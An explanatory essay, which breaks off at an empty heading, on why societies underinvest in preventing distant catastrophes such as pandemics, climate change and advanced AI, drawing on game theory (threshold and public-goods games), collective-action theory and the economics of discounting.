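# Why societies fail to act together against distant catastrophes

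## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Some dangers would harm everyone but lie years ahead and may never arrive, while the cost of preventing them falls now. Climate change is the most familiar example. People complain that societies respond too late or do too little despite early warnings, and they say much the same about pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Economists, psychologists and political scientists have tried to explain why, but their explanations are not always consistent with each other.

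Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the complaint into a thought experiment. *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, his January 2015 talk in Puerto Rico, included an exchange of emails in which a superior alien civilisation warns humanity, at a United Nations address, that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity's automatic reply is that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns. In an earlier version, published in a 2014 newspaper article by Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking and others, humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here. In both versions the aliens stand for AI that surpasses human abilities. In September 2023, Russell told a London audience that the emails had been coming for about a decade and now gave an arrival date "a decade or two" away, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Spies, scientists,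 defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*.

The story works because it removes most of the excuses for not responding. Everyone can see who sent the message, what it means and roughly when the visitors will come, whereas real warnings are rarely so clear. The story also treats humanity as a single recipient. A warning about a real danger goes to some two hundred governments, many more companies and billions of people, each of whom can wonder why they should be the one to answer. Russell himself gave a different explanation in 2023, saying that technology companies had spent decades telling governments that regulation stifles innovation. So the thought experiment illustrates the failure to respond well but leaves its cause open.

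### Terms

In everyday use, an existential threat is a danger that could kill all or most of humanity, or permanently ruin its prospects. The standard academic definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), covers anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. The word "premature" matters because, as the philosopher Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, physics guarantees that humanity will end at some point, so the aim cannot be to prevent extinction altogether. Bostrom's definition is a little narrower than the everyday one, since a plague that killed most people but left survivors able to rebuild would probably fall outside it.

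A slow-moving threat is a danger whose harm comes years after the choices that decide whether it happens. For example, a teenager who takes up smoking makes that choice decades before any lung disease appears. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016) describes "Slow Problems", in which small, hardly noticeable changes add up over decades, well beyond the period for which governments budget. The two ideas overlap but are not the same. A pandemic can cross the world in weeks, so it fits Olson's category poorly, but it is still a slow-moving threat because governments decide years beforehand how many laboratories, masks and vaccine factories will exist when it starts.

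A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not pay for it. If one resident pays for a streetlight, the neighbours can see by it too. Reiss (2021) gives this example in *Public Goods*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, along with economists' stricter definition, under which nobody can exclude others from the benefit and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Reiss describes measures against climate change as a global public good. Reiss also counts public health as a public good, because each infection a neighbour avoids lowers one's own chance of catching the disease.

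Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, as when a neighbour benefits from a streetlight but doesn't contribute to it. *The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity, 2025), in the same encyclopedia, describes two possible results of the incentive to do this. Sometimes enough people contribute to provide the good, and the rest free ride. Sometimes nobody contributes and the good never exists. Cullity still counts this as a free rider problem, even though nobody is getting anything for free. The second outcome is easy to overlook because if every country neglected a danger equally, there would be no obvious shirkers to blame.

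The other two terms come from game theory, where a "game" is any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. Two rival shops face one when each opens on Sundays to stop the other taking its customers, and both end up with the same trade as before but no day off. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kuhn, 2025) retells the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two arrested robbers in separate cells and gives each a reason to betray the other. Kuhn writes that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in 1950, and that Albert Tucker later added the prison story to make the idea easier for psychologists to follow.

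A coordination game is a game in which each player wants to cooperate if enough others do. Neighbours will turn out to clear snow from a shared lane if they expect company, and will stay indoors if they expect to shovel alone. Philosophers usually tell it as a story about hunters, who can catch a stag only by working together while any of them can catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, thinks the game has had too little attention next to the prisoner's dilemma, and describes the difficulty in it as one of trust. (Some writers use "coordination problem" more narrowly. For Cullity it means a failure of information, as when two friends who agreed to meet at the cathedral go to different cathedrals.)

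The remedy depends on which of the two games a danger resembles. In a coordination game, a believable sign that others will act is enough to make acting worthwhile. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same sign only makes it safer to do nothing, so someone has to change the rewards, for instance by fining those who don't act.

### Four kinds of inaction

Societies sometimes fail to act because people have not noticed the problem, a cause Olson emphasizes. Political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average. Over the half-century before Olson wrote, the planet had warmed by about 0.13 °C per decade, which is less than 0.03 °C in one appointee's time in office. Olson also cites an estimate by David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that changes slower than about 2 or 3 percent a year tend to escape political attention. Deforestation, at about 1 percent,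 is below that threshold, while college fees, which rose by more than 6 percent a year, make headlines. The estimate is one person's rule of thumb, based on too few examples to make the exact figure reliable.

Evidence about whether a society has noticed a problem comes from measures of attention, such as counts of news stories or the agendas of cabinets and boards. These measures can be misleading. According to Olson, the *New York Times* ran no lead item on climate change in 2010, but coverage had peaked only a few years earlier. Editors and readers had noticed the problem and then moved on. The political scientist Anthony Downs described this pattern in 1972, arguing that public interest fades partly because people come to see how much a solution would cost. If Downs was right, a gap in coverage can result from people not wanting to pay for a solution.

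Other people open the email and take it for a hoax. "It'll never happen" is the first stock response Russell lists. His example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who told a scientific meeting on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked to the atom for a source of power was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell picked this example because the sceptic turned out to be wrong, so it does not show how often sceptics are right.

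Disbelief can also be partial and reasonable. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic, warned that people developing AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, took the warning seriously but separated the claims within it. Someone might expect AI to have dangerous capabilities by 2030 without expecting companies to deploy it, safeguards to fail, or humanity to die as a result, and each of those steps needs its own argument. Surveys and forecasts are the natural evidence about belief, but only if they cover each step separately, because a question about whether AI is "dangerous" groups together people who disagree about which steps will happen.

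A person can also read the email, believe it, and prefer to spend the money on something else this year. Someone living alone on an island could make the same choice, since it does not depend on neighbours failing to do their part. Budgets, votes, and surveys of whether people would pay a given price for prevention all bear on this preference. Cullity makes a related argument about climate change, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Climate change is a free rider problem between nations, because they last for centuries and will all end up worse off than if all had limited their emissions. It is not a free rider problem between individuals, because today's old and rich will mostly escape the damage, which falls on younger people and the poor of the future. Each generation can pass the burden on in the same way, and the people who do so are not harming themselves as a group. Cullity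 calls this worse than a collective action problem. A generation could coordinate perfectly among its own members and still choose not to pay for prevention.

That leaves the people who believe the email and would pay their share, but pay too little or nothing because others are not paying. This is a failure to act together in the strict sense, and the one the two games describe. It is hard to see from outside, because a small budget for pandemic preparedness may mean that ministers never thought about pandemics, doubted the warnings, preferred to spend on hospitals, or were waiting for other countries. The best evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher changes what the other players do and holds everything else fixed. Records of negotiations also help when they show a government making its pledge depend on someone else's.

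People also judge whether there is a danger by watching what others do. Olson describes the bystander effect, the finding in social psychology that a person is less likely to help in an emergency when more people are present. Part of the explanation is that bystanders look to each other to judge whether anything is wrong, and stay calm if the others seem calm. Their inaction is closer to disbelief picked up from the people around them than to free riding, though the two can look alike from the outside, and a fine for not contributing would do little to change it.

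### The trouble with testing the claim

No existential catastrophe has happened, and nobody would be left to study one that ended in extinction. All the evidence on how societies respond to such dangers therefore comes from smaller dangers, laboratory games and mathematical models. Players in the laboratory usually risk modest sums over an hour or so. A model's results depend largely on the payoffs its builder chooses. Epidemics and floods have the large advantage of involving real budgets and real politics, but people survive them and learn. A town that neglected its flood walls can build better ones before the next flood. Nobody could learn from extinction in this way, so the record on floods may make societies look better at handling existential dangers than they are.

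The error could also run the other way. Cullity notes that contributing can serve one's own interest when there are few contributors and the good is important. For example, someone who would dodge a tax for a city's police might join a local patrol if there were no police. A large country that expected its own destruction might likewise pay for prevention whatever the others did. Nobody knows which of these effects is bigger, so smaller dangers are a better guide to the mechanisms that hold people back than to how strongly those mechanisms would operate when everything was at stake. Davila Montenegro makes a similar argument about forecasts of AI catastrophe. Researchers can still analyze the risk without any historical frequency, by studying mechanisms, testing components and questioning experts, but they should state their assumptions and what would change their minds.

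Success is also harder to see than failure. When a government pays for prevention and no disaster follows, observers may struggle to tell whether the policy worked or the alarm was false. Disasters that follow neglect leave victims and official inquiries, so any list of well-known cases will probably overrepresent failures.

Inaction is a failure only if acting was worthwhile given what people could have known at the time, which is hard to judge in the case of AI. In a 2019 book, Russell put his personal timeline for superintelligent AI at "say eighty years", and called it more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes the passage in his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, took Russell to be asking only for a few people to look into the problem. If Hanson read the book correctly, a government that did nothing beyond funding a few researchers in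 2019 was close to doing what one of the best-known people raising the alarm had asked.

Russell nevertheless argued in the 2015 talk for starting early, because commercial and military momentum would only grow and a global regulatory framework, if the world needed one, would take a long time to agree. The opposing worry is that early action would rest on poor information. Taylor reports that at the London event in 2023, the NATO official David van Weel wanted regulation quickly, but thought that rules written for that year's AI would be obsolete within two years and would probably inhibit innovation. Whether waiting is sensible depends on whether it brings better knowledge before the options run out, a question economists have analyzed in some detail.

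### Pandemics, climate change and AI

These three are the usual examples because each could hurt people in every country, experts have warned about each well in advance, and a country that prevents harm from any of them cannot keep all the benefit for itself. They differ in severity, since Covid-19 was not an existential catastrophe and researchers disagree about whether climate change could become one. They also develop at very different speeds.

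Pandemics unfold quickly once they begin, and they recur. In Project Syndicate in 2021, the economist Diane Coyle counted Ebola, SARS and MERS as warnings before Covid-19. Researchers can use the repeated outbreaks to compare countries, and to compare one outbreak with the next.

Climate change builds up over generations, and the yearly change is too small to feel. Olson compares recent warming of 0.13 °C per decade with a possible rise of up to 4.8 °C by the end of the century if emissions continue on their current course. The harm comes long after the emissions that cause it, and much of it falls on people who had no say in them.

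There has been no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from, and there is no agreed date for one. Russell put the arrival of his aliens, which stand for superintelligent AI, 30 to 50 years away in 2015 and a decade or two away in 2023. The eighty-year estimate was made between those years. In September 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quoted Coxon's estimate that things could be out of control by the end of the following year. Coxon was writing about humans losing control of AI, which is a different event from its arrival, and other experts would give other dates. But if the shortest estimates are close to right, AI is no longer a slow-moving threat, and impatience becomes a weaker explanation for doing little about it, because even voters who don't care about the year 2100 may care about next year.

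## Game theory: why each party leaves prevention to the others

A government can believe a warning and care about the outcome but still do very little, because most of the benefit of its effort would go to other countries. Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Each of *n* players decides how much of their money to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot brings a benefit *b* to every player, including those who gave nothing. Giving a unit costs the giver 1 and returns *b* to them, while the group as a whole gets *n* times *b*. If *b* is less than 1 and *n* times *b* is more than 1, giving benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off.

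Take ten countries that hold 10 units each, and let *b* be 0.3. Each country ends up with

10 − what it gives + 0.3 × what all ten give.

Suppose ten countries each have 10 units and can give any number of them to a common pot, which is tripled and shared equally among all ten. If every country gives everything, each ends with 30. If nobody gives, each keeps its 10. But a country that gives nothing while the other nine give everything ends with 37, its own 10 plus 27 from the pot. A country gets back only 0.3 of each unit it gives, so giving a unit leaves it 0.7 worse off whatever the others do. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, in which self-interested countries give nothing and end with 10 each when they could have had 30.

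Governments rarely do nothing, partly because the first steps are often cheap. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) starts from a standard model in which each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. A country acting alone stops when the next cut would cost more than the country would gain, but the group would want it to continue until the next cut cost more than all the countries together would gain. If that cost rises in a straight line, countries acting in their own interest make only 1/*n* of the ideal cuts, where *n* is the number of countries. That is half for two countries and a tenth for ten. The model therefore predicts too little prevention rather than none, and a country with a climate policy may only be doing what would suit it anyway.

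### When everyone knows the threshold

Some dangers have a threshold, and effort that falls short of it is wasted. Suppose the same ten countries face such a danger, and all of them know that the threshold is 50. Their contributions now bring no benefit except preventing the catastrophe. If the contributions total less than 50, each country loses a further 20, out of wealth that it could not have spent on prevention.

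If each country gives 5, there is no catastrophe and each ends with 5. A country that held back its share would save 5 and lose 20. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Giving nothing is also a Nash equilibrium. Each country then ends with −10, but one country acting alone can contribute at most 10 of the 50 needed, so it would lose its contribution as well as the 20. A country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, which makes this a coordination game.

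A treaty is well suited to settling such expectations, and Barrett argues that here it would need no outside enforcement, because the threat of catastrophe would leave any country that broke it worse off. His reasoning also applies to the ten countries. Suppose one of them leaves a treaty under which each gives 5, and the other nine commit to giving only 40 between them. If the tenth contributes all 10 of its units, it ends with nothing, and if it refuses, it ends with a loss of 10. It will therefore contribute, and end up worse off than if it had stayed in the treaty.

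This depends on the nine being able to commit first. Barrett defends the assumption by citing the custom in international law that states keep the treaties they join. If the tenth country could commit first to giving nothing, the nine would do better to cover the whole 50 than to lose 20 each. Uneven divisions like this are also stable, so countries that agree on the goal can still fight hard over how much each contributes.

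Countries may fail to prevent a catastrophe even when they know the threshold that triggers it. In one of Barrett's examples, with twenty countries, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50. But a country will stick to its share of the emission cuts only if its own loss would be at least 420.5. The two figures differ because the cuts also slow gradual warming for everyone, and a single country ignores the benefit to the other nineteen. Catastrophes of intermediate size therefore remain prisoner's dilemmas, while the worst ones become coordination games.

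The good outcome can also be fragile. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, note that if one player slips, the best response of the rest may be to stop giving as well. Once the ten countries can no longer reach 50, every further unit they give is wasted. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, added feedback to a threshold game, so that the danger grows and cooperation becomes more expensive as fewer players cooperate. In their model, universal refusal was always stable. Under some settings, substantial cooperation was also stable, and the starting levels of cooperation, risk and cost determined which state the population reached. If real dangers behave like this, waiting makes cooperation both more expensive and harder to start.

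### When nobody knows exactly where it is

Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each extra unit in the pot raises the chance of avoiding the catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 1 percent of 20, or 0.2, to the country that gives the unit, but giving it costs 1. No country will give, whatever the others do, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Yet all ten would be better off if they all gave everything, because they would be certain to avoid the catastrophe and each would end with 0 instead of −10.

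If the threshold lies between 45 and 55, each unit inside that range raises the chance of escape by ten percentage points, which reduces the giver's expected loss by 2. Cooperation is again stable when each country gives 5.5, which brings the total to 55 and makes everyone safe. A country that withdrew one unit would save 1 but lose 2 on average, and one that withdrew its whole share would save 5.5 but lose 11. It is also still stable for every country to give nothing, because no country can reach 45 by itself.

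The dividing line between these two cases is easy to find. If the range is *w* units wide, one more unit raises the chance of escape by 1/*w*, which is worth 20/*w* to its giver. That exceeds the cost of 1 only when *w* is below 20. So 20 is the critical width: with less uncertainty than that the countries have a coordination game, and with more they have a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derive the general rule:

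critical width = loss to each country ÷ (cost of a unit − benefit the unit brings its giver anyway).

In the worked example the units bring no other benefit, so the result is 20 ÷ (1 − 0) = 20. When Barrett and Dannenberg had students play such a game for money, cooperation broke down close to where the rule predicted.

This kind of uncertainty raises the amount countries ought to give but cuts the amount they do give to zero. If the ten countries know the threshold is 50, they need to give 50. If it could be anywhere from 0 to 100, their best joint plan is to give 100, because only that guarantees safety and each extra unit is worth 2 to the group. Barrett and Dannenberg give the polar ice sheets as a rough example. Judging by past climates, the sheets could tip at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. Countries might all agree that 350 is the right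 limit and still let concentrations pass 550.

Scientists may be able to narrow the range by detecting early signs of an approaching tipping point. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, calculated what self-interested players would do if such a warning arrived halfway through a game. Six players hold $40 each and lose 90 percent of what they have left if their contributions fall short of the threshold. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240 throughout, the model predicts that they will give about $11 in total. A warning that narrows the range to $84–156 raises this to about $99, with a 21 percent chance of meeting the threshold, and one that narrows it to $108–132 raises it to about $125, with a 70 percent chance. Cooperation therefore changes more gradually than in the worked example,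 where it switches on or off at a width of 20, but a vague warning still leaves disaster likely. Barrett adds that such signs may miss some thresholds, falsely indicate others, and appear only when stopping in time has become very expensive.

### Why doubt about the damage matters less

Suppose instead that the countries know the threshold is 50 but not how bad the catastrophe would be. Each might lose nothing or 40, with equal odds. The average loss is still 20, so a country that holds back its 5 still gives up 20 on average to save 5, and the game is unchanged. Barrett shows that this holds generally as long as countries care only about average results, because the expected loss takes the place of the known one.

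In the threshold game, countries have a strong incentive to do their share when everyone knows where the threshold is, because even a small shortfall brings the entire loss, however large that turns out to be. Uncertainty about the threshold's position weakens this incentive, since a small shortfall then makes catastrophe only slightly more likely. Barrett's example of a known threshold with unknown damage is the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year 2000 arrived. The date was fixed, and people acted even though nobody knew how serious the failures would be. Barrett notes that we will never know whether their work prevented a crisis or the fears were overblown.

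Barrett's result covers only doubts that leave the average loss unchanged. If the countries think there is only a one in ten chance of losing 20, and otherwise no loss, their expected loss is 2, and paying 5 to avoid it makes no sense for any of them or for the group. The result therefore doesn't cover much of the argument about existential threats, because sceptics usually doubt that the catastrophe would happen at all.

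The rule for the critical width suggests that a loss as large as human extinction would remove the problem, because the width grows in proportion to the loss. If each of the ten countries stood to lose more than 100, a unit would be worth more than it cost even if the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each country would give everything regardless of what the others did. Barrett draws the same conclusion from an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that under certain assumptions the possibility of ever larger catastrophes makes the expected gain from cutting emissions infinite. Every country should then want to mobilize its economy to cut emissions as it would for a war, on its own and without a treaty.

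No country has done that. Barrett rejects the assumption behind the infinite result, citing Kenneth Arrow's objection that people do not treat their own lives as infinitely valuable. Disbelief also lowers the expected loss, since a government that sees a 1 percent chance of losing 2,000 units is back to an expected loss of 20. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a good model of dangers that governments half believe in or expect to survive.

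### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

In the worked example, contributions add up, as they do in slowing climate change, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other ways contributions can combine. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides, while under a best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts.

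Polio eradication follows the weakest-link rule, because the virus can spread from one country where it survives back to all the others. Anomaly (2009) uses this example in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name. Free riding makes little sense here. If nine countries give 5 and the tenth gives 3, everyone gets protection worth 3, so the tenth harms itself too by holding back. A country that expects the others to do their part will usually want to do its own. The danger is that some country cannot do its part or has another reason not to, and Anomaly reports Barrett's suggestion that stable states everywhere might therefore count as a collective good. Prompt reporting of outbreaks works in much the same way. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) recalls that the Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak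 secret, which stopped other countries from defending themselves, and the disease spread around the world within weeks.

Deflecting an asteroid follows the best-shot rule, because a second successful mission would add nothing. Suppose an asteroid would cost each of the ten countries 20 and a mission costs 8. Any one of them would pay for the mission rather than be hit, but each would prefer that another country paid, and they may lose time finding out who will. If the mission cost 40, no country could pay for it alone with its 10 units, and they would face the threshold game again.

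Hirshleifer concluded that self-interest falls short by much less under the weakest-link rule than it does for goods that depend on total effort, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this ranking with real players in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). Hirshleifer also thought the ranking explained why people are so unselfish in disasters, because everyone is close to being a weakest link when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. That explanation would not apply to a slow-moving threat whose outcome depends on total effort, where nobody's contribution looks decisive.

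### Paying to find out

If ignorance about the threshold does so much damage, research is an obvious remedy. But it costs money, and whoever pays for it may share the results with people who did not. Two groups of researchers modelled this choice in 2026. In both models, players tend to copy others who are earning more rather than calculate, so profitable behaviour spreads.

Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, put 100 players into groups of eight. Contributing costs a tenth of a player's money, and if too few contribute, everyone risks losing what they have. The number of contributors a group needs changes from game to game, and players can pay to learn this number. Those who pay follow one of two crude rules. They contribute either only when the group needs at least four people or only when it needs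 fewer.

When the information cost a tenth as much as contributing, groups succeeded more often than without it at nearly every level of risk, but when it cost as much as contributing, they succeeded less often. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that information is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, because a player without it can always contribute and will waste at most that one contribution.

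Sharing made the information more useful, because one buyer could inform a whole group, and cooperation then took hold at lower levels of risk. Since one purchase was enough for everyone, the information became what economists call a best-shot good, and players could free ride on whoever bought it. At low risk, buyers earned less than the players who relied on them. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues let information travel through a network, fewer people bought it, though groups succeeded more often. Honest mistakes in passing it on did little harm, but false reports that no contributions were needed did a lot, especially when they came from the best-connected players. These reports spread further where fewer buyers could contradict them.

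In the other model, from *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty and adaptive strategy* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), players can pay to learn the risk. The chance of losing everything if the group fails varies from 0 to 100 percent. Some players always contribute, some never do, and others pay to see the risk and contribute only if it exceeds the level they tolerate. When that level was low, such as 20 percent, cheap information raised cooperation. When it was 60 or 80 percent, cheap information reduced cooperation below what it had been without informed players, because the risk they saw was usually too low for them to contribute. In those cases, making information more expensive raised cooperation.

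The effect of research on a real danger depends on what people would have done without it. A finding that the risk is lower than feared can weaken cooperation among people who were contributing as a precaution, and perhaps it sometimes should. In both models, players can also buy a perfect answer, which no scientist can offer. Barrett thinks much of the uncertainty about when the polar ice would tip cannot be reduced, and the critical width implies that research that narrows a range from 100 to 40 could leave cooperation no more stable than before.

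### Olson on group size, and Ostrom's reply

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are worse than small ones at serving their common interests. Each member of a large group gets a smaller share of the benefit, and so is less likely to gain enough to justify paying for the good alone. Olson thought such a group would usually need coercion or a separate reward for contributors.

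If the world in the worked example is split among twenty countries instead of ten, each holds 5 units and stands to lose 10. The total at stake is still 200, but the critical width falls from 20 to 10. With a threshold somewhere between 45 and 55, which ten countries could handle comfortably, each giver now only breaks even.

Threats to retaliate are also weaker in large groups. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett imagines the United States and Canada agreeing to clean up the Great Lakes, each on condition that the other does. If Canada cheats, the United States can go back to polluting, and Canada knows this would happen because the United States gains too little from cleaning up alone. In a large group, members who punish one defector by ending their own contributions hurt themselves and each other, so the defector can expect them to keep contributing.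 When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, other countries implemented it anyway.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom agreed that people face these temptations but argued that they are not helpless. *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines communities that share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water, many of which had managed these resources for generations without privatising them or handing them to the state. Unlike the players in the simplest models, the members could talk to each other. They made their own rules, watched whether others kept them, and punished offenders, lightly at first and then more severely. In the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept part of the fines. Enforcement is itself a public good, which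 everyone would like someone else to provide, and the share of the fines gave the official a reason to provide it.

In the worked example, with the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100, a country gains 0.8 for each unit it withholds. Any fine above 0.8 per withheld unit would therefore make giving everything worthwhile, even if nobody found the threshold or became less selfish. Barrett and Dannenberg, citing Ostrom, argue that when the fear of catastrophe is too weak to deter free riders, countries need some way to enforce cooperation themselves, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Anomaly thinks cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals also help explain why that treaty worked.

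It is unclear how far Ostrom's findings extend to the whole world. The villagers of Törbel could see each other's cows and keep an offender off the pasture. No country can shut another out of a stable climate, and the International Task Force on Global Public Goods stresses that no world government exists to collect fines. Countries can refuse to trade with a free rider, but they lose trade too, so each would rather leave the sanctions to the others.

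## Economic and political theory: how delay and uncertainty lower the priority of prevention

The ten countries in the worked example paid and lost within a single round. With a slow-moving threat they would pay now, and the harm would come decades later. People usually count a distant loss as smaller than an immediate one, and economists measure this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future gain or loss counts as smaller than a present one. In an example from *Debating Climate Economics*, a bank lends at 3 percent, so £100 today costs the borrower £103 in a year, and £103 next year has a present value of £100. For a loss that may or may not happen, the formula is

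present value = chance of the loss × size of the loss ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

where *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the loss.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss in 30 years. The expected loss is $500 billion. Removing the risk is worth about $371 billion today at a discount rate of 1 percent, $206 billion at 3 percent and $66 billion at 7 percent. The rate matters more the further away the loss is, as the same $500 billion shows at three distances:

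| Discount rate | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 30 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $453 billion | $371 billion | $185 billion |
| 3% | $372 billion | $206 billion | $26 billion |
| 7% | $254 billion | $66 billion | $0.6 billion |

A high discount rate is a reason to spend less on prevention, but rarely a reason to spend nothing. A $20 billion programme that removed the 30-year risk would be worth buying at any rate up to about 11 percent, so rejecting it would require some reason besides impatience.

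### Discounting, free riding and short terms of office

One such reason is that a country paying for the programme would get only part of the benefit. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a country that would bear 5 percent of the loss values removing the risk at about $10 billion, so it would turn down the $20 billion programme. Even at 1 percent the value is only $18.5 billion, and the country would fund the programme alone only at a rate below about 0.75 percent. Free riding is the obstacle here, because if twenty such countries split the cost, each would pay $1 billion to avoid a loss that it values at $3.3 billion even at 7 percent.

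Short terms of office have a similar effect. A government that has a four-year term and cares only about losses during it has no reason to prevent one that comes in year 30. If the 5 percent risk is instead spread evenly over the 30 years, the chance of the loss coming during that term is about 0.7 percent. For the country that would bear a twentieth of the loss, that is an expected cost of about $3 billion.

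With these figures, free riding divides the value of prevention by 20, a four-year horizon divides it by 7.5, and discounting divides it by 2.4 at 3 percent or 7.6 at 7 percent. The ranking depends on the assumptions. Free riding divides the value by only 4 for a country that would bear a quarter of the loss, and discounting at 7 percent divides it by more than 800 if the loss is a century away.

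Unelected officials can have short horizons too. In *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon*, a speech to insurers in London, Carney (2015), then governor of the Bank of England, said that the worst effects of climate change lie beyond the business cycle, the political cycle and the mandates of central banks. Carney put the horizon for monetary policy at two years and for financial stability at about a decade. Carney warned that by the time climate change is a defining problem for financial stability, it may be too late to stop it. An official who looks only ten years ahead gives no weight to a loss 30 years away, whereas discounting at 7 percent a year would still count it at 13 percent of its size.

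Neither free riding nor distance should hold back flood defences much, because the place that pays for them gets the benefit and the damage has already begun. Yet Peter Nicholson observes in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that governments have given far less attention to adapting to climate change than to cutting emissions. He attributes this to adaptation's large near-term cost and to competition for stretched budgets from needs that seem more pressing.

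### Where the discount rate comes from

Economists usually build the rate from two parts, using a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = δ + η × *g*

The first part, δ, is pure impatience, the amount by which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later. The second part reflects growing wealth. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, people will be richer in the future, and an extra dollar will mean less to them. η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

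The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government in which the economist Nicholas Stern called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and *g* at 1.3 percent, which gives a rate of 1.4 percent. In a climate model of the time, the economist William Nordhaus used values closer to 1.5 percent for δ, 2 for η and 2 percent for *g*, which give a rate of 5.5 percent. In the worked example, prevention is worth about $329 billion at Stern's rate and about $100 billion at Nordhaus's. For a loss a century away, the gap widens from about threefold to more than fiftyfold. Nordhaus (2006) concluded in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that Stern's call for urgent action depended decisively on a near-zero rate.

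Part of the dispute is moral. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher the rule is named after, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination, though he went on to try out a positive rate. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death today counts for as much as about 39 billion deaths 500 years from now. Parfit thought that people who discount usually have some other reason in mind, such as uncertainty or the greater wealth of future people, and should state that reason separately because it will not always apply.

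Stern largely agreed, and kept the 0.1 percent only to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. *Extinction risk and longtermism* describes this as the standard approach in economics. Over a century, a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction adds up to almost 10 percent. This reasoning is awkward for policies meant to prevent extinction, because a successful policy would lower the rate used to judge it.

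Nordhaus's argument compares spending on prevention with investing the same money elsewhere. At 5.5 percent, $100 billion invested today grows to about $500 billion in 30 years, as much as the expected loss in the example. Spending more than $100 billion on prevention would then leave future people worse off than investing the money for them. Nordhaus also thought a near-zero rate gave absurd results. In an example quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By Stern's method, it would be worth paying about $7 trillion today, or 15 percent of the world's consumption, to remove it.

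The investment argument is weaker for existential threats than for a minor harm such as a wrinkle. It assumes that someone saves the money for future people and that the money can make up for what they lose, but money cannot compensate people who have died. The growth term has a similar flaw, since a catastrophe might leave survivors much poorer than people today, and an extra dollar would then be worth more to them. *Discounting Nordhaus* objects instead that taking the rate from financial markets attributes the preferences of people who own capital to society as a whole.

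Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low discount rate but thought the right rate was much less certain than economists supposed. That uncertainty favours prevention. If the correct rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, the average of the two present values in the worked example is $218 billion, the same as at a single rate of 2.8 percent. For a loss in 100 years, the equivalent single rate falls to 1.7 percent, because the present value at 7 percent adds almost nothing to the average.

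### Present bias

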